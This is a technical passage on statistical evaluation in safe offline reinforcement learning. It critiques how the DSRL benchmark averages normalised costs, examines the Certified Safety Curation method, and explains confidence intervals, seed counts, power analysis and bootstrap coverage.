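The rule also accepts policies that are safe only because they barely function. On AntVelocity, CPQ and BEAR-Lag both count as safe with a cost of 0, but their reward of −1.01 is far below the lowest return on record. Neither is the best safe method on that task, since others have rewards of about 0.98, but the result would still add to a count of the tasks on which each method is safe.

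Liu and colleagues propose four criteria in order of importance: obeying the constraint, earning reward, learning from imperfect data and resisting outliers. The main table covers the first two. To test the other two, they supply filters that alter the datasets. One filter relabels up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, to imitate dangerous behaviour that happened to go well. Under this filter, CPQ's cost on Safety Gymnasium rose sharply and its reward fell. Another filter removes trajectories, and most methods had higher costs when trained on fewer of them.

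A normalised cost also doesn't show episode length. *Certified Safety Curation* gives lengths of 100 to 300 steps for its BulletSafetyGym tasks, compared with a benchmark horizon of 1,000 elsewhere. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps allows 2% of steps to be unsafe, while a limit of 10 over 200 steps allows 5%. Two policies with a normalised cost of 1 can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in their share of unsafe steps.

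### Averaging over three limits

Using several limits makes sense because a company may want a stricter or looser limit than the one in a paper, and a method tuned for a single limit may fail at others. Liu and colleagues compare their approach to measures that summarise a classifier over all possible thresholds. The problem is averaging the normalised costs before checking them against 1.

Suppose a policy costs 15 in every episode. Its normalised cost is 1.5 at a limit of 10, 0.75 at 20 and 0.375 at 40. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest limit by half. In general, if κ is the tightest limit and the others are 2κ and 4κ, a policy with a constant cost C gets

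$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{\kappa} + \frac{C}{2\kappa} + \frac{C}{4\kappa}\right) = \frac{7C}{12\kappa}.$$

This is below 1 for any cost up to 1.71 times the tightest limit, or 17.1 for a limit of 10 and 34.3 for a limit of 20.

A method that adapts to the limit can exceed even more of the limits and still count as safe. Costs of 12, 24 and 20 at limits of 10, 20 and 40 give normalised costs of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.5, which average 0.97 even though the method exceeds two of the three limits. Averaging can also make a method count as unsafe when it stays well below two of the limits. For example, costs of 25, 10 and 10 at the same limits give an average normalised cost of 1.08.

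BC-All's published results show this. It imitates the whole dataset and ignores the limit, so its expected cost is the same at all three limits and can be calculated from the published average. On PointGoal1, its published average of 0.95 corresponds to a cost of about 33. That is 1.63 times the tightest limit of 20, yet BC-All counts as safe. *Certified Safety Curation* trained its own behavior-cloning policy on the same data and measured a cost of 36.9, which supports the estimate.

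BC-All counts as safe on seven of the 38 tasks. On four of those seven (PointGoal1, PointPush1, PointPush2 and CarPush2), its average is above 7/12, or 0.583, so its cost must exceed the tightest limit, though only narrowly on PointPush1. Reporting how many of the three limits each method met would avoid this problem and still show how well the method adapts.

### Averaging over tasks and seeds

An average over tasks has a similar weakness, because one very bad task can outweigh several good ones. In the main 2023 table, BC-Safe has an average cost of 1.2 on MetaDrive, which is above the threshold, but its costs on the individual tasks are 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25, so it exceeded the limit on only one of the three. The appendix reports all nine MetaDrive tasks, including the one with a cost of 3.25, and the average there is 0.58, which makes BC-Safe look safe.

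The 0.58 hides the failure, while the 1.2 exaggerates it. In the text, Liu and colleagues write that BC-Safe's cost stays below 1 on all tasks, but their complete table shows it above 1 on seven of the 38. Three of those seven values are 1.10 or lower. The two worst are 3.25, on MetaDrive's hard task with sparse traffic, and 3.38, on a task in which a car drives in circles.

Averaging over seeds can hide policies that exceed the cost limit, which matters most to a user who will deploy a single policy. The PointCircle1 task in *Certified Safety Curation* has a cost limit of 25. The five trained policies had a mean cost of 21.0 over 2,000 episodes each, so the method passes. But three of the policies averaged between 4.7 and 7.3, and the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1. Someone who trained a single policy this way would have roughly a two-in-five chance of getting one that exceeds the limit.

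### Reporting in 2026

Two 2026 papers replace the three limits. The FOCAL experiments use the limits from FISOR, an earlier method, and *Certified Safety Curation* uses those from the papers it compares against.

| | Liu and colleagues (2023) | *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* | *Certified Safety Curation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 38 | 26 | 15, plus 5 in a transfer test |
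| Limits | 10, 20, 40 or 20, 40, 80, averaged | 10 in Safety Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere | 20 or 25, and 10 in the transfer test |
| Seeds for the main method | 3 at each limit | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per trained policy | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Spread | none | standard deviation over runs | 95% interval over seeds |
| Main cost figure | normalised | normalised | raw |

Using a single limit removes the averaging problem, and reporting the spread across runs reveals failures that aren't visible in the mean. FOCAL has an average normalised cost of at most 1 on all 26 tasks, so it counts as safe on every one. On CarGoal2, however, its mean cost is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. Because costs can't be negative, these figures are possible only if one training run produced a policy with a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, and the other two produced policies with costs close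 to 0.

The same reasoning applies to other tasks. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the largest of three numbers is always at least 0.58 standard deviations above their mean. FOCAL's result on CarButton2 is 0.91 ± 0.41, so its worst run was at 1.15 or higher. Its worst runs were also above 1 on two MetaDrive tasks, where the results are 0.89 ± 0.22 and 0.86 ± 0.28. At least four of the 26 tasks on which FOCAL counts as safe therefore include a run that broke the limit. FISOR also counts as safe on all 26 tasks, and at least two of them include such a run. These are minimum counts, because a run can exceed the limit even when the mean and standard deviation don't prove it.

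### Why the tables cannot be merged

All three papers report results for plain behavioural cloning of the full dataset, which offers a check on whether readers can combine these tables to compare more methods. This table shows the method's normalised cost, with the raw cost in brackets. For the 2023 results, the raw cost comes from the formula for a constant policy.

| Task | Liu and colleagues | *Certified Safety Curation* | FOCAL experiments |
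|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton2 | 1.24 (43) | 1.81 (45) | 4.47 (45) |
| CarButton1 | 1.38 (47) | 1.74 (43) | 6.19 (62) |
| CarGoal1 | 0.33 (11) | 0.90 (22) | 1.54 (15) |
| Walker2d | 3.88 (133) | 0.50 (10) | 6.19 (62) |
| HalfCheetah | 13.1 (449) | 5.31 (106) | 17.93 (179) |

On CarButton2, the raw costs are almost identical, but the normalised costs differ by a factor of 3.6 because the limits differ. On CarGoal1, cloning fails only in the FOCAL experiments, although its raw cost is lower there (15) than in *Certified Safety Curation* (22). A merged table of normalised costs would therefore make the FOCAL clone look worse.

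Converting everything to raw costs helps, but on Walker2d the raw costs still range from 10 to 133, which the limits can't explain. Part of the reason may be that cloning is unstable on this task. *Certified Safety Curation* trained its full-data clone only once and got a cost of 10, but cloning randomly chosen parts of the same data gave an average of 73 ± 42 over five seeds. A new method's result can be compared fairly only with baselines from the same experiment.

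CDT's results show the same problem, even though CDT takes the target cost as an input and is supposed to adapt to the limit. Its normalised cost on CarGoal1 is 1.21 in the 2023 table, 1.47 in *Certified Safety Curation* and 3.15 in the FOCAL experiments. The corresponding raw costs are about 41, 37 and 32, so the raw cost falls as the normalised cost rises. The figure of 41 is based on the assumption that CDT's cost hardly depends on its target. *Certified Safety Curation* tested this on CarGoal1 by lowering the target from 25 to 5, and CDT's cost rose from 37.8 to 40.9. On this task, CDT behaves much like the constant policy in the earlier example.

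### Certified Safety Curation

*Certified Safety Curation*, from September 2026, reports intervals and a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the training data, not the cost of the trained policy. The method is for users who can't write down a cost for every step but can judge which of two short clips looks safer, and can sometimes say whether a whole episode went over its limit. The experiments use the benchmark's own cost function to generate these judgements.

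First, a neural network learns from the clip comparisons to give each state a safety value, and each trajectory's score is the average value of its states. The user then labels 200 randomly chosen trajectories as over or within the limit. A statistical test based on these labels determines how far down the ranking the selection can go. It starts with the top 15% of trajectories and moves to larger selections until one fails. Finally, a policy is trained to imitate the selected trajectories.

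Suppose the log has 2,000 trajectories, so the top 15% contains 300, and about 30 of the 200 labelled ones fall among them. The user wants at most 25% of the selection to be unsafe. If 76 of the 300 were unsafe, just over the target, an average of 7.6 of the 30 labelled trajectories would be unsafe. The test calculates how likely it would then be to see as few unsafe labels as the user found. With the paper's tolerance of 10%, the selection passes if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. If the first selection fails, the procedure falls back on a cautious selection that it marks as uncertified.

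In symbols, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\text{a certificate is issued and } \text{unsafe}(S) > \alpha\big] \le \delta,$$

where unsafe(S) is the unsafe share of the selection S, α is 0.25 and δ is 0.1. The probability covers issuing a certificate and being wrong, so it isn't the chance that a given certificate is wrong. On HalfCheetah, the procedure issued a certificate in 24% of 2,000 simulated label draws, and in 4.7% of all draws the certificate was false. The guarantee holds, but about one certificate in five was false. On Ant, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one was false.

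At these settings, four of the 15 main tasks received a certificate. The trained policies had a mean cost within the limit on 12 of the 15, the same number as BC-Safe, which needs a label for every trajectory. Certified data and safe policies are separate matters, and the results differ in both directions:

- On Ant, the procedure refused a certificate because even its best-scoring selection was more than 25% unsafe. The policy trained on the fallback selection had a mean cost of 1 against a limit of 20.
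- On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy had a mean cost of 59 ± 62 against a limit of 20.

One passage of the paper describes the Swimmer selection as certified, but the results table doesn't include Swimmer among the four certified tasks, and an appendix attributes the failure to the fallback selection. The true unsafe share was within the target, but the procedure had not certified the selection.

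The Swimmer interval runs from −3 to 121. Cost cannot be negative, and an interval from five seeds is rough, but its width shows that the trained policies differed greatly. The 2023 format would have reported only a normalised cost of 2.94. For 13 of the 15 tasks, the interval lies entirely above or below the limit. The exceptions are Swimmer and PointCircle1, whose cost of 17.5 ± 17.0 counts as safe against a limit of 25.

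A policy trained only on safe trajectories can still be unsafe, because imitation errors can accumulate over an episode. The clearest example is BC-Safe, which trains only on trajectories within the cost limit. Its policies still had an average cost of 37 on Swimmer, where the limit was 20, and 33 and 44 on two tasks with a limit of 25. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, training data with a mean cost of 40 produced policies with a mean cost of 109.

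Cleaner data can still help a method that otherwise fails. On CarGoal1, CDT's cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8 when it was trained on the certified selection, and its reward fell from 26.1 to 7.5. CDT stayed within the limit in all 36 runs on certified selections from the four tasks. In the transfer test on CarRun, however, one of three CDT runs exceeded the limit, even though only 5% of the selection was unsafe. Cloning all of CarRun's data was safe, so the violation seems to come from CDT itself.

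### Guarantees for the trained policy

The same paper also bounds the behaviour of the policies themselves, but this requires running them. For the violation rate, it counts the episodes over the limit and calculates an exact upper bound. For the expected cost, it uses a bound by Maurer and Pontil, which for costs between 0 and T is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \bar{C} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7T\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

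where V is the sample variance and n is the number of episodes. With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the last term alone is about 71 for 100 episodes. No policy could pass a limit of 25 with that few, even if it never incurred a cost. With 2,000 episodes, the term is 3.5.

*Certified Safety Curation* therefore ran 2,000 new episodes for each policy. On ten of the 15 tasks, the bound was within the limit for all five seeds. CarButton2 was safe by mean cost, at 18.4 against a limit of 25, but the bound for its worst seed was 26.1, so its safety couldn't be guaranteed for every seed. The larger test didn't change any of the 15 verdicts based on mean cost, so 100 episodes per policy and five seeds had been enough for those verdicts.

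### For and against mean cost

Mean cost is a defensible metric for DSRL because the benchmark's constraint limits expected cost, which mean cost estimates. A method that solves this problem perfectly may still exceed the limit in many episodes, so ranking it by violation rate would penalise it for not meeting a requirement that isn't part of the problem. Mean cost also allows comparison with earlier papers, which report it. For this reason, FOCAL evaluates its policy by mean cost although it trains the policy to avoid violations in individual states, and it states that the results don't establish state-wise safety.

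In some applications, the mean is the right measure. If cost is the number of minutes a robot blocks an aisle, the sporadic and steady policies from the first table both block it for about 9,000 minutes over 1,000 episodes, and the warehouse operator may not care how those minutes are distributed. A violation rate also exaggerates small differences near the limit. With a limit of 25, it treats a cost of 26 as a full failure and a cost of 25 as a success.

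Mean cost is least suitable as a safety metric when a single high-cost episode can cause serious harm. For policies with an acceptable mean cost, *Certified Safety Curation* gives upper bounds, at 90% confidence, on the violation rate, which is how often episodes exceed the cost limit. All three results below use a limit of 25.

| Policy | Mean cost | Verdict by mean | Violation rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
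| CarGoal1, clone of all data | 22.4 | safe | 41% |
| PointGoal2, calibrated selection | 20.8 | safe | 32% |
| PointButton2, calibrated selection | 28.4 | unsafe | 38% |

The CarGoal1 bound comes from 100 episodes and corresponds to about 34 violations. The other two bounds come from 500 episodes each, so they are closer to the observed rates. The CarGoal1 and PointButton2 policies both exceeded the limit in about a third of episodes, but only the PointButton2 policy counts as unsafe. Over all 15 tasks, the bound was 22% for the calibrated method and 24% for BC-Safe, compared with 63% for behavior cloning on all the data. Filtering the data therefore prevented most of the violations, but the methods that count as safe on 12 tasks still exceeded the limit in about one episode in five.

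A zero-violation criterion would be much stricter. FOCAL's normalised cost rounds to 0.00 on ten of its 26 tasks, so it could meet the criterion on at most ten, and FISOR on at most seven. Even if all 60 evaluation episodes on a task are free of cost, the true share of episodes with a cost could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence.

Reporting the violation rate alongside the mean requires no extra episodes, because the experimenter already has each episode's cost. Estimating the CVaR of cost takes more data. With 20 episodes, the 10%-CVaR is the average of the two highest-cost episodes, and for the sporadic policy there is a 12% chance that both have zero cost.

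## How many runs a safety claim needs

The DSRL rule counts a method as safe when its mean cost is below the limit, regardless of how uncertain that mean is. Suppose the limit is 10, and a researcher trains a method with three seeds and gets policies with costs of 6, 8 and 13. The mean is 9, so the method passes. If a fourth seed gave a cost of 14, the mean would rise to 10.25 and the method would fail.

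### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The **standard deviation** measures how much single runs differ from each other. For S runs with scores x₁ to x_S and mean x̄, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{S-1}}.$$

The three costs differ from their mean by −3, −1 and 4, so their sample standard deviation is s = √(26/2) = 3.61. More runs give a better estimate of this spread but don't shrink it.

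The **standard error** is s/√S, here 2.08. It measures how far the mean of three runs typically lies from the mean over all possible seeds, and it shrinks with more runs.

A **95% confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For roughly normal scores, the usual interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{S}}.$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and accounts for s being an estimate. It is close to 1.96 for many runs but 4.30 for three. The interval for the example is 9 ± 4.30 × 2.08, or about 0 to 18, so the three runs are compatible with an expected cost anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice the limit. A researcher who only wants to rule out high costs can use a one-sided bound, which has a smaller multiplier of 2.92, but that bound is 15.1, still above the limit.

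If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, more seeds would narrow the interval as follows.

| Seeds | Multiplier | 95% interval for the mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.0 to 18.0 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 4.5 to 13.5 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 6.4 to 11.6 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 7.3 to 10.7 |
| 60 | 2.00 | 8.1 to 9.9 |

The whole interval first falls below 10 at 53 seeds.

Papers print standard deviations, standard errors and confidence intervals the same way, after a ± sign or in brackets, so readers have to check which one is reported. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* reports the standard deviation over five seeds. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives only means in its main table and puts the standard errors, also over five seeds, in an appendix. *ACSAC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives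 95% confidence intervals over four seeds. For five runs with a standard deviation of 10, the three conventions would give ±10, ±4.5 and ±12.4.

FOCAL's normalised cost on CarButton2 was 0.91 ± 0.41 (mean ± standard deviation over three runs). The 95% confidence interval for the expected cost extends 2.48 standard deviations on each side, from −0.1 to 1.9. A cost can't be negative, so the normal approximation is rough here. Still, three runs with this much spread are too few to show that the expected cost is below the limit.

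### Episodes do not replace seeds

Evaluation episodes take little compute compared with training, but episodes of the same policy should not be counted as independent data points, because they all depend on what that policy learned. If one seed produces a reckless driving policy, all 20 of its episodes will reflect that recklessness.

With S seeds and E episodes per seed, the variance of the overall mean is

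$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{S \cdot E}.$$

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean costs, and σ_episode is the standard deviation of cost across episodes of one policy. Running more episodes reduces only the term on the right.

DSRL uses three seeds and 20 episodes per seed at each cost limit. If the standard deviation is 4 between seeds and 10 between episodes within a seed, the variance of the mean cost is 16/3 + 100/60 = 7, so the standard error is 2.65. Treating the 60 episodes as independent gives √(116/60) = 1.39, about half the true value. It also makes the confidence interval's multiplier too small, because the multiplier should reflect three seeds rather than 60 episodes. With a mean cost of 6, the mistaken 95% interval is about 3.2 to 8.8, which seems safely below a limit of 10, but the correct interval would typically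 reach 17.

The same 60 episodes are worth more when they come from more policies:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2.65 |
| 12 | 5 | 1.73 |
| 60 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 3 | unlimited | 2.31 |

The mistaken formula applies only to 60 separately trained policies. With three policies, even an unlimited number of episodes leaves a standard error of 2.31.

A simple way to avoid the mistake is to average each policy's episodes into one score and calculate the standard error from those scores. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on statistical tests for reinforcement learning, does this with the last 100 evaluation episodes of each run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) also averages 100 episodes per run. The spread between such scores already includes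 the episode noise left after averaging, so there is no need to estimate the two variances separately.

The best division of a fixed computing budget depends on how expensive training is. If one training run costs c_train and one episode costs c_episode, the variance is lowest at

$$E = \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{episode}}}}.$$

If training takes an hour and an episode takes a second, the standard deviations above give 2.5 × 60 = 150 episodes per seed. After that, computing time is better used to train another seed.

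When every run uses the same log, the confidence interval also leaves out the variation between datasets, so it only describes the results of retraining on that log. This is enough for a company that has only one log and wants to know whether retraining on it is risky, but not for the fixed-environment form of the percentile criterion, where the failure probability also accounts for which dataset is drawn.

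### Failures that no run has shown

An average can also look certain because the runs missed a rare failure. Suppose that 95% of training runs produce a policy with a cost of 5 and the other 5% produce one with a cost of 205. The expected cost is 15, above a limit of 10. But there is a 77% chance that five runs all have a cost of 5, in which case the standard deviation and the width of the confidence interval are both zero.

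Some published tables contain intervals of zero width. For one maze domain, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 0% after offline training, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0, rounded to whole percentages. The interval shows that the four seeds gave similar results, but another seed could still do better.

It is possible to put a limit on failures that haven't occurred. Call a run a failure if its policy has an expected cost above the limit, or if it falls more than ζ below the baseline. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

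$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If n independent runs all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for larger n. For three runs the bound is 63%, so three successes are compatible with a procedure that fails more often than it succeeds. A procedure that fails in one run out of ten would succeed in all three runs 73% of the time.

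To support a percentile criterion by showing at 95% confidence that a procedure fails in at most 5% of runs, an experimenter needs at least 59 runs if none fails and 93 if one does. Showing that it fails in at most 1% of runs takes at least 299 runs with no failures or 473 with one. These counts assume that the experimenter knows whether each run failed, which requires enough evaluation episodes for every policy.

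The earlier bound of 4.9%, from 60 episodes without any cost, applies only to the three policies tested in those episodes. The chance that a fourth training run produces a policy that incurs costs could still be as high as 63%.

The same arithmetic makes a 1%-CVaR over a handful of seeds meaningless. With five runs, the worst 1% is a twentieth of a run. The formula with partial weights then returns the score of the worst run, which is also what it returns for the 5%-, 10%- and 20%-CVaR. Five runs have a 95% chance of including none from the worst 1% of all possible runs, and in that case the reported figure can't be worse than the true 1%-CVaR and will usually be better. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one such run, and one run is still a poor estimate of the average of that tail. The experiments with 100,000 runs had 1,000 in the worst 1%.

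A researcher could instead fit a normal curve to a few runs and read the tail from it, but that estimate is believable only if failures are extreme cases of ordinary variation. A learner that misjudges one rare action and therefore learns a bad policy fails for a different reason. In the earlier ten-run example, nine runs had a mean normalised performance of 0.644 and a standard deviation of 0.207. A normal curve fitted to those nine puts the 1%-CVaR at 0.644 − 2.665 × 0.207 = 0.09, slightly above the baseline, but the tenth run scored −1.8.

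### Calculating the number of runs in advance

The number of runs needed to estimate a mean well enough depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. Colas and colleagues explain how to calculate this number using power analysis, which accounts for two possible errors. The probability of a false positive, or claiming a difference that doesn't exist, is α. The probability of a false negative, or failing to detect a real difference, is β. The power of a test is 1 − β.

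Their example compares two versions of DDPG, an online learning algorithm, on the HalfCheetah robot. One explores by adding noise to its actions, and the other by adding noise to its network's parameters.

1. They ran a pilot study with five seeds per version. The mean returns were 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382, and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990.
2. They chose the difference to detect, ε = 1,382, and the error rates they would accept, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2.
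3. For each possible number of runs N, they calculated

$$\beta = F\!\left(t_\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/N}}\right),$$

where F is the cumulative t-distribution and t_α is the threshold above which the test declares a difference.

4. They ran the experiment with the smallest N that met the target for β.

With N = 5, the standard error of the difference is 745, so the difference is 1.85 standard errors. This is just below the threshold of about 1.88, so roughly half of such experiments would miss the difference (β = 0.51). With N = 10, the difference is 2.62 standard errors and the threshold is 1.74, which lowers β to 0.19. With ten seeds per version, Colas and colleagues measured a difference of 1,633, which the test detected.

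Ten seeds per version is a low estimate because it is for a one-sided test, in which the researcher decides in advance which version should be better. For a two-sided test, the same formula gives 13 seeds per version.

A larger problem is that the standard deviations have to come from the pilot, and five runs estimate them badly. In this example, the second version's standard deviation was 990 in the pilot and 1,454 with ten seeds. Colas and colleagues illustrate the effect of such an error using normal distributions with a true standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 0.9. The true standard deviation gives a requirement of 17 runs, but a pilot that underestimates it by 0.4 gives seven, and with seven runs the test would miss the difference about 54% of the time. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is more than most published experiments use, and a final experiment larger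 than the calculation suggests.

The method also works for comparing a single algorithm with a cost limit. The researcher uses the distance between the expected cost and the limit instead of the difference between two algorithms. With a limit of 10, a standard deviation of 3.6 between runs, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, a one-sided test needs the following numbers of seeds.

| True expected cost | Distance to the limit | Seeds |
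|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 22 |
| 9 | 1 | 82 |

When many seeds are needed, halving a method's distance from the limit roughly quadruples the number required. Five seeds can therefore be enough for a method that stays far below the limit, provided its runs vary as little as assumed. DSRL's ranking favours methods that stay just below the limit, which need the most seeds to show that they are safe.

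### When bootstrap intervals are too narrow

Scores in reinforcement learning often don't follow a normal distribution, so many researchers use the bootstrap instead of the t-formula. They draw S scores at random, with replacement, from the S they have and calculate the mean. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. This assumes that drawing from the observed runs resembles drawing from all possible runs.

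With costs of 6, 8 and 13, there are 27 equally likely bootstrap draws, including 6, 6, 6 and 13, 13, 13. Each of these two has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval is 6 to 13. This is much narrower than the t-interval of 0 to 18. No bootstrap interval for the mean can extend beyond the best and worst runs. If the true distribution is symmetric, all three runs fall on the same side of its mean a quarter of the time, so an interval labelled 95% contains the true mean only 75% of the time, a share called its coverage.

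Colas and colleagues found a similar problem in real runs. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested them for a difference. Since all the runs came from the same algorithm, a correct test would give a false positive 5% of the time. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave one about 10% of the time. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

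The largest test of coverage among these studies is in *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024), which argues that benchmarks can't support the claims researchers usually base on them. The team ran each of eight standard online algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart. This gave roughly 37 million runs, enough to treat the results as the true scores. They then drew 1,000 smaller experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm and environment, and calculated bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's average normalised score over the environments. An experiment failed if any algorithm's true score lay outside its interval.

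Their text concludes that researchers shouldn't rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. The caption of their coverage plot gives minimums of 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how the average weights the environments and the algorithms used for normalisation. The minimum of 10 applies to a weighting whose intervals are valid but too wide to separate the algorithms. Even with 100 seeds, the intervals averaged 0.15 to 0.18 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more if no algorithm was best everywhere.

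Agarwal and colleagues got better results with the bootstrap. They trained one algorithm 200 times on 26 Atari video games, then checked how often bootstrap intervals from smaller samples of those runs contained the 200-run value. The intervals were too narrow with three runs, but coverage was good from about ten. Some measures were still imprecise despite good coverage, and they estimate that a study using the median score over games needs 50 to 100 runs to address the statistical uncertainty.

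The two studies tested their intervals differently. Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm at a time, with 260 scores to draw from when each of 26 games had ten runs. Jordan and colleagues required eight intervals to be correct simultaneously, and they normalised each score by the performance of other algorithms, which is also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the interquartile mean, which is more stable because it drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. However, a failed run in the lowest quarter has no direct effect on this mean, so a narrow interval around it is little evidence of safety.

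The figure of 100 seeds comes from online algorithms, a particular set of environments and a demanding claim about all of them together, so it is not a universal minimum. Neither study tested offline methods or constraint costs. Runs from 25 other games can't support a safety claim about a single task. If the procedure fails in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 seeds will produce no failures.

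### The cost of training

Jordan and colleagues note that highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds, and estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. They use small environments themselves, and argue that rigorous benchmarks are practical only when a run takes a few minutes and a cluster with thousands of cores is available.

On larger tasks, this many runs soon becomes impractical. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. At that rate, a hundred runs per game would take about 55 years. The helicopter test of SPIBB took about an hour per run, so 299 runs of one method at one setting would take 12 days. Running 299 seeds on each of DSRL's 38 tasks would mean 11,362 runs per method, even with a single cost limit. At an hour each, those runs would take 16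 months on one processor. A well-equipped laboratory could manage that for one method, but not for every setting it tries.

There is less reason to stop at five runs when training takes little compute. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 seeds for an online method on a board of 25 squares. Fifty runs without a failure would put the failure probability below 6%, compared with 45% for five runs.

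### What a small study can still claim

A few runs can disprove a safety claim much more easily than support one. A single run over the limit shows that the procedure can produce an unsafe policy. If one of three runs fails, the failure probability is at least 1.7% at 95% confidence, which contradicts a claimed δ of 0.01. If two of the three fail, it is at least 13%, which also contradicts a δ of 0.05.

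A study can also limit its claim to the policies it trained. A company that intends to deploy one policy doesn't need to know how often the algorithm produces bad ones. With a trustworthy simulator, it can run that policy for 299 new episodes, and if none exceeds the cost limit, the policy's violation rate in that simulator is at most 1% at 95% confidence. The claim no longer holds if the company retrains the policy.

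Pooling runs across tasks gives a claim about the benchmark as a whole. If three runs on each of 38 tasks, 114 in total, produce no failures, the average failure probability over the tasks is at most 2.6% with 95% confidence. The bound for any single task is still 63%, so the pooled result does not help someone whose application resembles only one of them.

Jordan and colleagues suggest treating small benchmarks as demonstrations of what can happen and adding experiments on how an algorithm works. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers they examined from NeurIPS 2022, 131 included benchmarks but only 51 included experiments on how an algorithm works. In an example of such an experiment, they tested whether methods that encourage exploration improve a policy everywhere or only in the states it often visits. They ran each algorithm 100 times in a small environment and measured how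 far the value of every state was from the optimum, which final scores would not have shown. When only one run is feasible, they suggest pausing it, changing one component, measuring the short-term effect and restoring the run to its original state.

A single run is enough to check some safety properties. For example, SPIBB is supposed to copy the baseline's probability for every action with too little data, and a researcher can check this in every state of a small environment. The check would reveal a programming error that a mean over five seeds could easily hide, but it would not show how well the policy performs.

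Small studies are more useful when others can combine their results. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the score of every run. If twelve groups each trained the same method five times on the same task with the same settings, they would together have 60 runs. That is enough to test for a failure probability of 5%, provided the groups also publish the runs that failed.

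## Comparing methods statistically

When two methods are compared, the results of both are uncertain, so a few runs can easily suggest a difference that doesn't exist. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues ran the same program as if it were two algorithms, with five seeds each, on the HalfCheetah robot. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.031, and researchers usually claim a difference when this value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods are equally good on average. A bootstrap put the difference in return between 259 and 1,564 with 95% confidence.

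### Two methods on one task

The test in that example was **Welch's t-test**, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1 + s_2^2/N_2}},$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and N₁ and N₂ the numbers of runs. The researcher claims a difference if t is further from zero than a threshold taken from Student's t-distribution. In the earlier ten-seed comparison of two versions of DDPG, the difference was 1,633 and the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454. The difference is therefore 2.85 standard errors, and the threshold is about 2.11. Welch's test allows the two methods to have different variances, but it assumes independent runs with roughly normal scores.

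A **permutation test** doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. If the two methods behave identically, their names can be swapped between runs without affecting the comparison. The researcher shuffles the names many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the names. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, two of the 20 assignments give a difference that large, so the p-value can't go below 0.10. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four runs per method.

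To compute a **bootstrap interval for the difference**, the researcher resamples each method's runs separately and subtracts the means, then claims a difference if the interval excludes zero. In the pilot study for the DDPG comparison, with five seeds per version, the bootstrap interval ran from 795 to 2,692, while Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. The later ten-seed experiment supported the bootstrap result, but the bootstrap also produces many false positives with so few runs.

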